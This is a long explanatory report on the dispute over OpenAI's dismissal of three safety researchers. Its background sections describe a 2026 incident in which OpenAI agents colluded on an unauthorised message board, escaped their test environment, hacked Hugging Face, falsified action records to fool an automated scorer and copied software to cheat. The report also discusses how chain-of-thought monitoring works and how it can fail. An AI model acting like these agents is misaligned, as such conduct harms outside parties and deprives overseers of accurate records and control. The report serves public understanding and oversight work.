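# The dispute over why OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang

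## The three researchers and the events before their dismissal

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on the safety of its models: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, but they say they did their jobs within the working norms of the time. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Chan's Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot check much of what is in dispute.

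Most of what the public knows about Korbak, Balesni and Wang comes from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and published on 8 October. The career details in the letter are their own account.

Korbak wrote his doctorate on using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others, to make language models behave as people intend. He then worked on the same techniques at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. At OpenAI he co-wrote the company's safety strategy and studied how well people can follow a model's written reasoning, and why that had become harder with the Astra models, OpenAI's newest line. In the summer of 2026 he was the technical point of contact for METR, the outside group that investigated a serious incident involving OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves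 over a long period. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), an article in Fortune, also describes him in this role.

Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a safety organisation set up in 2023, where he studied misalignment, AI behaviour that departs from what its makers intended. According to the letter, he was one of the first people to notice that AI models had begun to recognise when they were being tested. At OpenAI he ran alignment evaluations, took part in the same incident investigation as Korbak, and oversaw work with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable.

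Wang first joined OpenAI in 2019 as a policy research intern. She later led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. According to the letter, she co-led the safety cases program. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Forlini calls her a program manager on the safety team. Both descriptions can be true, but they mean that "three researchers", the usual phrase in the press, fits Wang a little loosely. The letter uses the phrase "three safety and alignment employees".

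Wang also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for this, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among them. The idea was acceptable to discuss at OpenAI, whose own report on the summer's incident, published in August, includes the phrase "pacing capabilities when needed".

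### METR and the Hugging Face incident

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with a focus on the risk that people lose control of them. Only a developer can see its unreleased models and internal logs, so without outside examiners everyone else has to take its word for how the models behave. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling severe risks, states that it consults outside experts partly to build confidence that it keeps its commitments. In November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called an outside opinion on safety work "increasingly important and valuable", as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

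METR wants more than occasional access. After the July incident, it urged companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst in depth to find out what drove the behaviour and how training had produced it. The Decoder reported that METR would ideally have independent researchers carry out those investigations, or at least review them.

The incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. Agents that should have worked in isolation found ways to communicate, left their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for information that would help them pass the test. No person had told them to do this. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, though OpenAI stated in *The Hugging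 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its customers' data was not affected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity three days later, and on 21 July the company announced that its agents were responsible. It has since called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

On 29 July OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms of an outside investigation. It covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how their reasoning developed and whether they tried to conceal what they did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice, with more data each time. METR took no payment but accepted free use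 of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

The result, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August. It showed an episode on a scale that earlier accounts had not conveyed:

- About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.
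- Agents recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway, partly out of a general inclination to help other agents.
- About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained records of actions that agents had falsified. The cases it saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not human readers.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Its emphasis differs somewhat from that of METR's report. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and cared less about stealing answers. OpenAI named the search for solutions online as a primary driver, but also described how much the agents reasoned about the scorer.

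METR's report describes several limits on its findings. There was so much data that the three investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from the data. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and knew the report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but METR stands by its conclusions.

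OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it kept the right to remove non-public information from what they published, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim passages of agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, for intellectual property reasons. METR therefore received a good deal of confidential material that summer with OpenAI's approval. Anyone alleging that an employee told METR too much would have to show where the approved sharing stopped, and METR has published only an outline of the terms.

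### Chain-of-thought monitorability

Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they act or answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and chain-of-thought monitorability is how well people can use it to detect what the model is doing or intends.

OpenAI's August report describes an agent whose task was to recreate a piece of software. The agent got hold of the original, copied it into its submission and received a high score. Someone who looked only at the finished work would have seen a success, but the agent had written in its chain of thought: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." A person who reads that line, or a second program that scans for such lines, can catch the cheating.

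The METR investigation relied on the same kind of evidence, using about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Some agents had falsified the record of their actions but did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning, so in this case the reasoning was probably more trustworthy than the rest of the record. METR marks passages of it whose meaning its investigators could not settle. Readable evidence also helps only if someone acts on it. An OpenAI team had observed some of the agents' unauthorised communication in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. After the incident, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring chains of thought.

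Monitorability can disappear in at least two ways. First, if developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it actually does. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Second, a new design could let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numerical states that nobody can read as text. If that design also made models more capable or cheaper to run, a company that kept its models' reasoning readable could lose ground to competitors that adopted it.

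That is why safety staff treated the matter as a problem for the whole industry. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak, Balesni and Wang started a cross-industry position paper on it, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose subtitle calls the technique a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Two of them were lead authors. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues write that the monitorability of the most advanced models is already getting worse, and they ask companies not to go ahead with developments that would reduce it further. For support they quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had publicly called chain-of-thought monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction" and spoken of preventing "a race into unmonitorable architectures". The three and the company's scientific leadership had publicly agreed, at least on the principle. But an effort to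 hold several companies to that principle requires their employees to discuss unreleased technology with one another, which can put company secrets at risk.

### The bodies the letter addresses

The three sent their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because they considered these bodies responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI.

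The Safety and Security Committee ranks above OpenAI's management because it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. The computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs the committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can delay a model's release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure to raise capital more easily. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed the change.

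Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The letter therefore went to at least one person who already shared the researchers' alarm about the technology, whatever he thought of their dismissal.

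According to OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group is made up of company leaders from different parts of the business, who oversee the framework and recommend safeguards. When OpenAI updated the framework in 2025, it explained that the group also assesses the risk that remains once those safeguards are in place and advises the company's leadership, which decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

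About the Mission Advisory Council Korbak and colleagues give no detail beyond its name and its share in that responsibility.

### Timeline, July to 9 October 2026

The exact day of the dismissals is not established. The letter, published on Thursday 8 October, and OpenAI's reply the next morning, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), both date them to "last week". Since the Wall Street Journal already had the story on Thursday 1 October, OpenAI must have dismissed the three between Monday 28 September and that Thursday. The other dates below come from OpenAI and METR up to the end of August, and mostly from Forlini and NPR after that.

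- 8–13 July: OpenAI's agents organise on an unauthorised message board and attack Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its agents were involved.
- 29 July: OpenAI and METR agree on the scope of an independent investigation.
- 26 August: METR and OpenAI publish separate reports on the incident.
- 1 September: The Information, a technology news outlet, publishes an article on concerns about how well people can monitor the Astra model.
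- 12 September: Altman promises to expand outside evaluators' access to OpenAI.
- 28 September–1 October: OpenAI dismisses Korbak, Balesni and Wang.
- 1 October: The Wall Street Journal reports the dismissals, and OpenAI gives the press its first statement.
- 7 October: OpenAI shares a memo from a research leader with its staff, by the company's own account.
- 8 October: The three researchers publish their letter.
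- 9 October: OpenAI replies to the letter with a company statement on X.

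## What OpenAI said, and how its explanation developed

### The first statement, 1 October

On the day the dismissals became public, OpenAI gave several news organisations the same short explanation. It told the news agency AFP that it had "parted ways with three individuals" and that its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It said this violated its policies and broke "the trust essential to our work". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) quotes the statement to AFP, and a spokesperson gave CBS the same sentence about the investigation. Because these reports all quote OpenAI, they don't independently confirm its account.

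In its first statement, OpenAI alleged both rule-breaking and a breach of trust. These are separate complaints, because an employee can break a rule on confidential files without losing managers' trust, or lose it without breaking any rule. Most of the attention to "breach of trust" came a week later.

"Mishandled" can describe many acts, including sending a confidential file to an outsider, opening one meant for another person, storing it in the wrong place, or discussing it with a colleague who has no need to know about it. OpenAI did not tell reporters which it meant. Tech Times UK noted the next day that the company had specified neither the material nor how the three had mishandled it.

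On 1 October, OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct involving people with access to confidential material, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A "pattern" could mean that each of the three researchers did something wrong repeatedly, or that each did one thing and OpenAI saw the three cases as connected.

The claim that the three passed information to an outside group came from sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. Tech Times UK reports that the Journal described the recipient as a third-party organisation that evaluates AI models. METR fits that description, but so do other groups, and OpenAI did not identify one. OpenAI's first statement accused the researchers of mishandling information,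 which may or may not mean leaking it to outsiders. Because headlines combined the two claims, many readers probably thought OpenAI had publicly accused the researchers of such a leak.

OpenAI did not name anyone in that statement either. The Journal and Bloomberg identified the three. It is not known who told the Journal about the dismissals, but Korbak and colleagues write that they did not share the news with the media and would have preferred to avoid publicity.

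### The memo to staff

OpenAI also gave its employees an explanation. It says it shared a memo from a research leader with them on 7 October. Forlini, however, presents an internal memo as part of OpenAI's response to the researchers' letter, which became public on 8 October.

Both can be right if OpenAI's leaders had the letter before the public did. That is plausible, because the letter's phrase "every person on this email thread" suggests that the three had emailed it to people at the company. The memo may also have been a response to unrest that had begun earlier. Forlini reports that controversy among OpenAI's staff appeared to have continued since the first statement and that it prompted the three to write. The order affects whether the memo can be read simply as OpenAI's own account of its reasons, because if its author had already seen the letter, the memo is at least partly a rebuttal.

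Employees were hearing things that the public was not. Korbak and colleagues refer to "various versions of events circulating" among staff, and blame "internal and external communications" about the firings for making former colleagues afraid to speak. They do not attribute any particular version to management.

A reorganisation had put OpenAI's safety teams under its research leadership, which may explain why a research leader, and not a personnel department, wrote the memo to staff about the dismissals. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that those teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. The leaders who oversaw the company's research therefore also oversaw the kind of work that Korbak, Balesni and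 Wang did, though this does not identify the memo's author.

### The research leaders' note, 9 October

OpenAI's second public statement, the research leaders' note, appeared on X hours after the letter. Chan attributes its words to OpenAI, not to a named executive. It is much more detailed than the first statement and warmer in tone. OpenAI now called the three by their first names and, as quoted by CBS News, wrote that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

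The words "thorough" and "clear" are new, and both relate to complaints in the letter. Korbak and colleagues had written that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on. The two sides contradict each other if OpenAI means that the rules for that investigation were clear, but both could be telling the truth if it means older, general rules on confidential information. The phrase "established company procedures" in the first statement could also refer to either set of rules.

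In their letter, the three mention a rumour involving a board-level memo, separate from the memo to staff, and write that nobody ever raised this allegation with them. If OpenAI's investigators relied on the rumour, they did so without asking the people they suspected, which would be hard to call thorough. If it was only office gossip, the complaint has no bearing on the investigation.

The most consequential sentence comes next. OpenAI wrote that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it stood by its decision. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) quotes the sentence in full. What this undisclosed breach might be is a matter of rumour and inference, but the wording itself is ambiguous in three respects:

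- "Beyond" could refer to conduct that the letter does not mention. It could also mean that conduct the letter does mention was worse than the three admit.
- OpenAI alleges one breach and does not attribute it to anyone in particular. All three may have taken part, or only one of them.
- The sentence has no date for the discovery. Most readers will assume that OpenAI found the breach before it dismissed the three, and that is the natural reading. If investigators found it only afterwards, it could not have been a reason for the decision, although the company might still cite it as a justification.

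OpenAI then denied the motive the researchers suspected, writing that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed an employee for raising concerns. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes both statements. Wang disputed the second claim in a post on X, writing that the three "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances", Forlini reports.

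In October, "speaking out" referred to something all three had recently done. On 10 September Balesni wrote online that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above ten per cent. The next day Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that the company allowed him to say so. Wang warned about the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities. Tech Times UK collected these posts and found no reporting that linked the posts to the dismissals.

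OpenAI's denial covers raising concerns and speaking in public, but not dealings with outside evaluators. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI could fire someone over messages to METR and still say, truthfully as it understood the matter, that the decision had nothing to do with speaking out. The wording doesn't settle whether work with outside evaluators is a way of raising safety concerns or a question of confidentiality, so readers who hold the first view will find the denial evasive and those who hold the second will find it complete.

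Much of the rest of the note is conciliatory. OpenAI wrote that it was "deeply sad about this outcome" and praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", according to BNN Bloomberg. It agreed with them that keeping advanced models monitorable needs a commitment from the whole industry, and pointed to its own spending, publications and open-source tests in this area. OpenAI also wrote that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors and would give details within weeks.

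The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. The company answered at least the general worry with a promise, and anyone could check later whether it had kept it. The praise is weaker evidence about the dispute. A company that valued its critics and dismissed them for other reasons might write it, but a company with something to hide could easily write the same sentence.

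The letter also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. The News International summarises the company's replies on assessors, monitorability and open debate, but does not mention a reply to this request, which is the one most closely tied to the allegations. A published rule would have let outsiders compare what the three did with what OpenAI permitted.

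### The remarks to Fortune

In a Fortune article published later the same day, OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three employees, including several clear violations of its policies for handling information. Forlini reports that OpenAI gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

As Forlini reports them, OpenAI's comments to Fortune did not link the firings to METR, but they did not deny a link either. A denial would have contradicted Korbak's account of what he heard in person.

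### The wordings side by side

| OpenAI's account | Conduct alleged | Alleged of whom | Rule cited | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement, 1 October | Mishandling sensitive information and breaking trust | "These individuals", as a group | "Our policies" and "established company procedures" | The company's own investigation |
| Further remark to CBS News, 1 October | A pattern of misconduct | People with access to confidential material | Policies on handling sensitive company information | The same investigation |
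| Research leaders' note, 9 October | Policy violations and a further "significant breach of trust" | All three for the violations; nobody in particular for the further breach | "Clear policies on handling sensitive information"; none for the further breach | A "thorough" internal investigation |
| Remarks to Fortune, 9 October | A pattern of misconduct with several violations | The three employees together | Policies for handling information | The company's own findings |

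The core of OpenAI's explanation did not change over the nine days. Each time, the company said its own investigation had found that the three broke its rules on information, and it described them as a group. Each of the three has since described a different situation: Korbak's contact with METR, materials that Balesni shared during work with other companies, and Wang's access to an executive's email. "They violated clear policies" could be accurate if each broke a different rule in a different way, with different degrees of fault, but someone who reads only OpenAI's statements would more likely think the three did the same thing together.

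On 9 October, OpenAI added the further breach and a denial of retaliation, and described both its policies and its investigation in stronger terms. CBS had already reported the pattern of misconduct on the first day, although anyone who first read about it in Fortune might think OpenAI added it later.

OpenAI did not say in any of these accounts which policy the three had allegedly broken or what information they had mishandled. It did not name a recipient or confirm that there was one. It also did not say when the conduct took place or who did what. Without at least some of these details, outsiders cannot test the allegation, and the three can respond only to what they believe OpenAI is alleging.

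### A changed explanation or a staged one

When an employer changes its reasons for firing someone, people may suspect that the first reason was false, so it matters whether OpenAI did this.

There is a fair case that OpenAI's explanation changed. In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three researchers of breaching procedure. They then published a letter in which their conduct looked mostly like ordinary work, along with a fault in an email system that Wang says she reported herself. Within hours OpenAI alleged something more serious, without describing it or citing a rule. Such an accusation is convenient for the company because, whatever the researchers explain, it can answer that there is more. The emphasis also moved from procedure to trust. Chan reports the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", and quotes OpenAI as writing that it could not do its work "without a high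 degree of trust".

On the other side, OpenAI never withdrew a statement or contradicted an earlier one. The supposedly new themes can be traced to its remarks on the first day, when it already alleged both broken trust and repeated misconduct. The timing also has an innocent explanation. OpenAI's first statement was short and did not name the three, who then published a detailed account that the company considered incomplete. A company in that position might well reply that the account left something out, even if it had known about the missing part all along.

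OpenAI's public statements better fit the second reading, that it gave one explanation in stages. They offer only limited support for it, because a statement as general as "mishandled sensitive information" is compatible with almost any later detail, from a misdirected email to a deliberate leak. The reading would be wrong if it turned out that the undisclosed breach had nothing to do with the handling of information, or that OpenAI learned of the breach only after the three had left.

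## Korbak's account: fired over how he communicated with METR

Korbak says OpenAI gave him a reason for firing him, but only orally. In a post on X that linked to the joint letter, he wrote that the company called him into a meeting with its head of safety, where he learned that OpenAI no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. Forlini quotes him as saying he was fired "because of the way I communicated with METR", which OpenAI presumably told him at the same meeting. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. He received no further details, according to Chan.

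This account rests on Korbak's word. A reason given orally leaves no text to compare with the company's public statements, so confirmation would have to come from the head of safety, anyone else in the room, or notes of the meeting. Chan reports that OpenAI disputed the researchers' version of events, but the denial he quotes is about the company's motive, not what anyone said to Korbak.

If the head of safety did raise lost trust at the meeting, then it was part of OpenAI's case before the public argument began, which supports the view that OpenAI gave a single explanation in stages. This is weak evidence, because Korbak wrote his post a week after OpenAI had publicly accused the three of breaking "the trust essential to our work", and he may have remembered the meeting in those terms.

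By Korbak's account, OpenAI objected to "the way" he communicated with METR, which may mean that he sent the wrong material, used the wrong channel, skipped an approval or wrote to the wrong person there. His reply is a good answer to the charge that he had no business talking to METR, but it doesn't answer any of these narrower complaints. If he is right that OpenAI refused to say more, he could hardly have answered them.

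### How information reached METR

As technical point of contact, Korbak was involved in the process by which OpenAI shared confidential material with outsiders. No public document lists his duties, but METR's report on the Hugging Face incident describes that process in enough detail to show what someone in his role would have had to handle.

The permission came from OpenAI as a company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company worked with METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment, which "informed its own analysis". The agreement of 29 July set the seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period under study, 26 June to 13 July.

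METR's investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data, which OpenAI's staff selected and supplied. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR questioned how OpenAI had assembled its datasets and, after a second draft, pointed out that the material was incomplete. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

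The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers "in some depth" about the agents' behaviour and where the data came from. They did most of the analysis on OpenAI's premises and some of the writing elsewhere. In a few places METR notes that its investigators added a passage after leaving and could not check a detail, which suggests that the raw transcripts stayed with OpenAI. Between visits, the investigators and OpenAI must have exchanged drafts and questions through some other channel. METR does not describe that channel, which is a likely source of a dispute about "the way" somebody communicated.

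The last step was OpenAI's review of the report. Besides limiting the quotations from agents' reasoning, OpenAI cut some context on how it had trained the main model and details of how often the agents' working environments reset. OpenAI and METR tried to agree on wording to describe what was missing. OpenAI also commented on the text more generally, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. At the top of the published report, METR states that OpenAI made no unmarked redactions that were important to METR's conclusions.

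This review protected secrets from the public but not from METR, which had already seen the material. OpenAI could decide in advance what to hand over in a written dataset. But an employee speaking with METR, or quickly answering a written question, had to decide on the spot what to share, and nobody could take the answer back.

METR's report contains two examples of how wide-ranging such conversations could be. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, well before the period under study. Another said that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their behaviour, but METR was not allowed to investigate that possibility. OpenAI could have removed both remarks from the report but left them in. It had described the earlier message boards in a public talk, so the first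 remark revealed little. Still, the remarks show that OpenAI's researchers discussed more than the seven questions with METR, and that the company accepted at least some of this.

### The limits on METR's access

Outsiders mostly complained that OpenAI had given METR too little time and access. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, a Fortune newsletter published four days after the dismissals became public, that OpenAI let METR and Redwood in for six days and was criticized for not giving them more.

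Much about the investigation's scope was open to criticism. The investigators could not question the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. They could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not examine the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

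OpenAI loosened some restrictions as the work went on. It invited METR back with better data, raised the limit on how much text METR's analysis software could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, and let METR use a model without the filters that had blocked questions about hacking. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use the research model either. METR called the company "very forthcoming" and the exercise an excellent precedent, though it wrote this in a report that OpenAI had reviewed.

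The limits help explain why the letter calls close communication with METR "essential to building trust". Investigators who cannot look things up themselves depend on someone to explain what they are seeing. METR's team at first thought PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was the stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. A contact who wanted the investigation to succeed would have had good reason to explain a great deal and many chances to explain too much, but this does not show that Korbak did so.

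### An approved recipient and a forbidden message

Someone can be authorised to speak to an outsider and still break a rule when they do. Suppose a hospital brings in auditors to find out why a machine dispensed the wrong doses of a drug, and makes a pharmacist, Anna, their contact. She is allowed to give them the machine's records for June through a secure shared folder. One evening an auditor asks what a column in the records means. Anna answers from her private phone with a screenshot that explains the column but also shows the manufacturer's plans for its next machine.

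The auditor was entitled to an answer, and it was Anna's job to give one. But she broke a rule about channels by using her own phone, and a rule about content by sending the plans. She would have broken only the channel rule if she had cropped the plans out of the picture, and only the content rule if she had put the full screenshot in the shared folder.

Now suppose Anna's manager had been in the same phone chat for weeks and had answered questions there himself. The written rule about the folder would be unchanged, but it would be much harder to call Anna's use of the phone serious misconduct. The manager's example would not excuse sending the plans, unless he had been sending similar material too.

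Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, was a contractor for METR rather than a member of its staff. This complicates the case because an agreement might cover the whole organisation or only named people on the team. If it covered only those people, a message to anyone else at METR could have broken it, even though "METR" was an approved recipient.

A security team could reasonably insist that staff send confidential details to an outside group only by an approved route, even if it trusts the people there, because the group could be hacked. On 31 August, five days after the incident report came out, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and they later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, and nothing connects the incidents to Korbak.

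### Written policy and working norms

The main factual dispute is whether the rules were already settled. OpenAI refers to "clear policies" and "established company procedures", while Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation "was without precedent" and that internal policies "were being developed in real time".

OpenAI came closest to naming a rule when it told the Wall Street Journal that the three had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", as Nolan quotes it. That sounds like a general policy for all staff. If so, the dispute is about how the policy applied to METR's visit, whose own rules were unsettled. OpenAI could argue that the policy applied wherever the agreement with METR made no exception. Korbak could argue that the company had asked him to share sensitive information, so he could not tell from a rule against sharing it what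 he was allowed to share.

The letter says that Korbak "made every effort to act within OpenAI's policies as they then stood" and "did his best to handle this with care". These claims about effort and good faith leave room for an honest mistake, and the letter acknowledges that some policies were in force. It is firmer about his role, saying that the three do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". That statement addresses whom he spoke to and why more than what he sent.

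The letter also appeals to the norms that had governed OpenAI's work with outside groups "since its early days". This is in slight tension with the claim that the investigation had no precedent. Both can be true if Korbak faced a new situation and followed the existing norms. But norms developed for ordinary model tests may have been a poor guide to investigating a security breach, where some of the evidence concerned the company's own defences.

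The claim that OpenAI was making up the process as it went along has some outside support. The visits, the data and the technical limits all changed within three weeks, while OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way. These changes show that the investigation was improvised, but not that the confidentiality rules changed too, since a company can revise a timetable without revising those rules.

When the investigation began in July, OpenAI and METR already had a way to share confidential information and control what became public. METR had described its approach to protecting such information in February. In May, it published its first *Frontier Risk Report*, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta let it test internal models and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it published. This history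 makes OpenAI's phrase "established company procedures" more plausible than the letter alone would suggest, but it equally supports Korbak's claim that sharing sensitive material with METR was normal.

The letter's strongest point here may be its audience. The claim about policies developing in real time begins "As every person on this email thread understands well", and the addressees included OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members are company leaders. Some of them probably knew how the investigation had run, so the three risked being contradicted if the claim was false. This is a reason to take the claim seriously, but no addressee is known to have endorsed it.

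Records that OpenAI should have, if they exist, could decide most of this:

| Record | It would support OpenAI if | It would support Korbak if |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement of 29 July and any later changes | It excluded the material or the channel that he used | It permitted them or left the choice to OpenAI's contact |
| OpenAI's information policies, with the date of each version | A specific rule was in force when he sent the messages | The rule came later or did not cover approved investigations |
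| His instructions as point of contact | He needed approval for each disclosure | He could decide for himself what METR needed |
| His messages to METR | They revealed secrets that METR had no need to know | They answered METR's questions, with managers copied in |
| The file of OpenAI's internal investigation | It identifies a breach and shows that he knew the rule | It relies on a rule that nobody had shown him |

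The dates of the messages matter as much as their wording, because if OpenAI tightened its rules in mid-August, the same message could have been acceptable on the first visit and a violation on the third. METR should also have the agreement and the messages, so it could in principle confirm their contents. But without OpenAI's internal policies and Korbak's instructions, they might not show whether he needed approval before telling METR what he did.

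### Whether OpenAI has denied a link to METR

Korbak says he was fired over how he communicated with METR, but OpenAI did not link his dismissal to METR in its explanation to Fortune. The two accounts do not flatly contradict each other, because OpenAI has not denied, in the statements described so far, that his contact with METR played a part in the decision. An improper message to METR would count as mishandling sensitive information, so both sides could be describing the same event, with OpenAI leaving out the recipient.

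OpenAI could have had ordinary reasons to leave METR out. Employers often avoid discussing the details of a dismissal, and naming METR would have led reporters to ask it what it had received. The omission also helped OpenAI, which had promised in September to give outside evaluators more access. Announcing that it had fired the man who dealt with one of those evaluators because of those dealings would have looked bad, even if he had clearly broken a rule.

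Some earlier reporting is consistent with Korbak's account. On 1 October, a week before Korbak publicly named METR, the Journal's sources said the three had shared information with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. This partly corroborates him if the sources had knowledge of OpenAI's case, but not if they heard the story from friends of the researchers. On 5 October, Nolan wrote that OpenAI still had not named the organisation and that it was unclear whether the information was related to the company's incidents.

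Nolan also cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at the centre of OpenAI's investigation concerned the architecture of its infrastructure. That would fit a dispute over METR. The agents had built their message board inside a system that OpenAI used to distribute software packages, so METR could hardly understand the attack without learning how parts of the infrastructure worked. But Bloomberg's description, as Nolan gives it, covers the investigation of all three researchers, not Korbak specifically, and would fit a disclosure to someone else just as well.

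### METR's response

METR has not taken a side in its own publications. Its list of updates up to 5 November doesn't mention the firings, though the list would not include any remarks by staff on social media.

METR discussed the Hugging Face incident publicly in written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate. METR posted the testimony on 30 September, the same week OpenAI dismissed Korbak. On 22 October it published the results of another project with OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The firings evidently did not end the relationship, and OpenAI later made METR one of its embedded assessors. This suggests that OpenAI did not think METR itself had behaved badly, which is compatible with either account of Korbak's conduct.

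METR's silence is poor evidence about who is right, because the organisation has acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it may also have promised to keep its exchanges with OpenAI confidential. In August, before the dismissals, it did thank OpenAI's "forthcoming and collaborative researchers" for making time at short notice. This praised the openness of the staff as a group during the investigation, for which Korbak was the contact. METR could judge whether that openness had been useful, but it was much less able to know what OpenAI had told its employees to keep to themselves.

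## Balesni's shared materials and Wang's access to an executive's email

Balesni, like Korbak, says OpenAI objected to his contact with outsiders, but most of his defence concerns a different project. Wang says she opened an email by mistake because she could still see an executive's inbox.

### What OpenAI told Balesni

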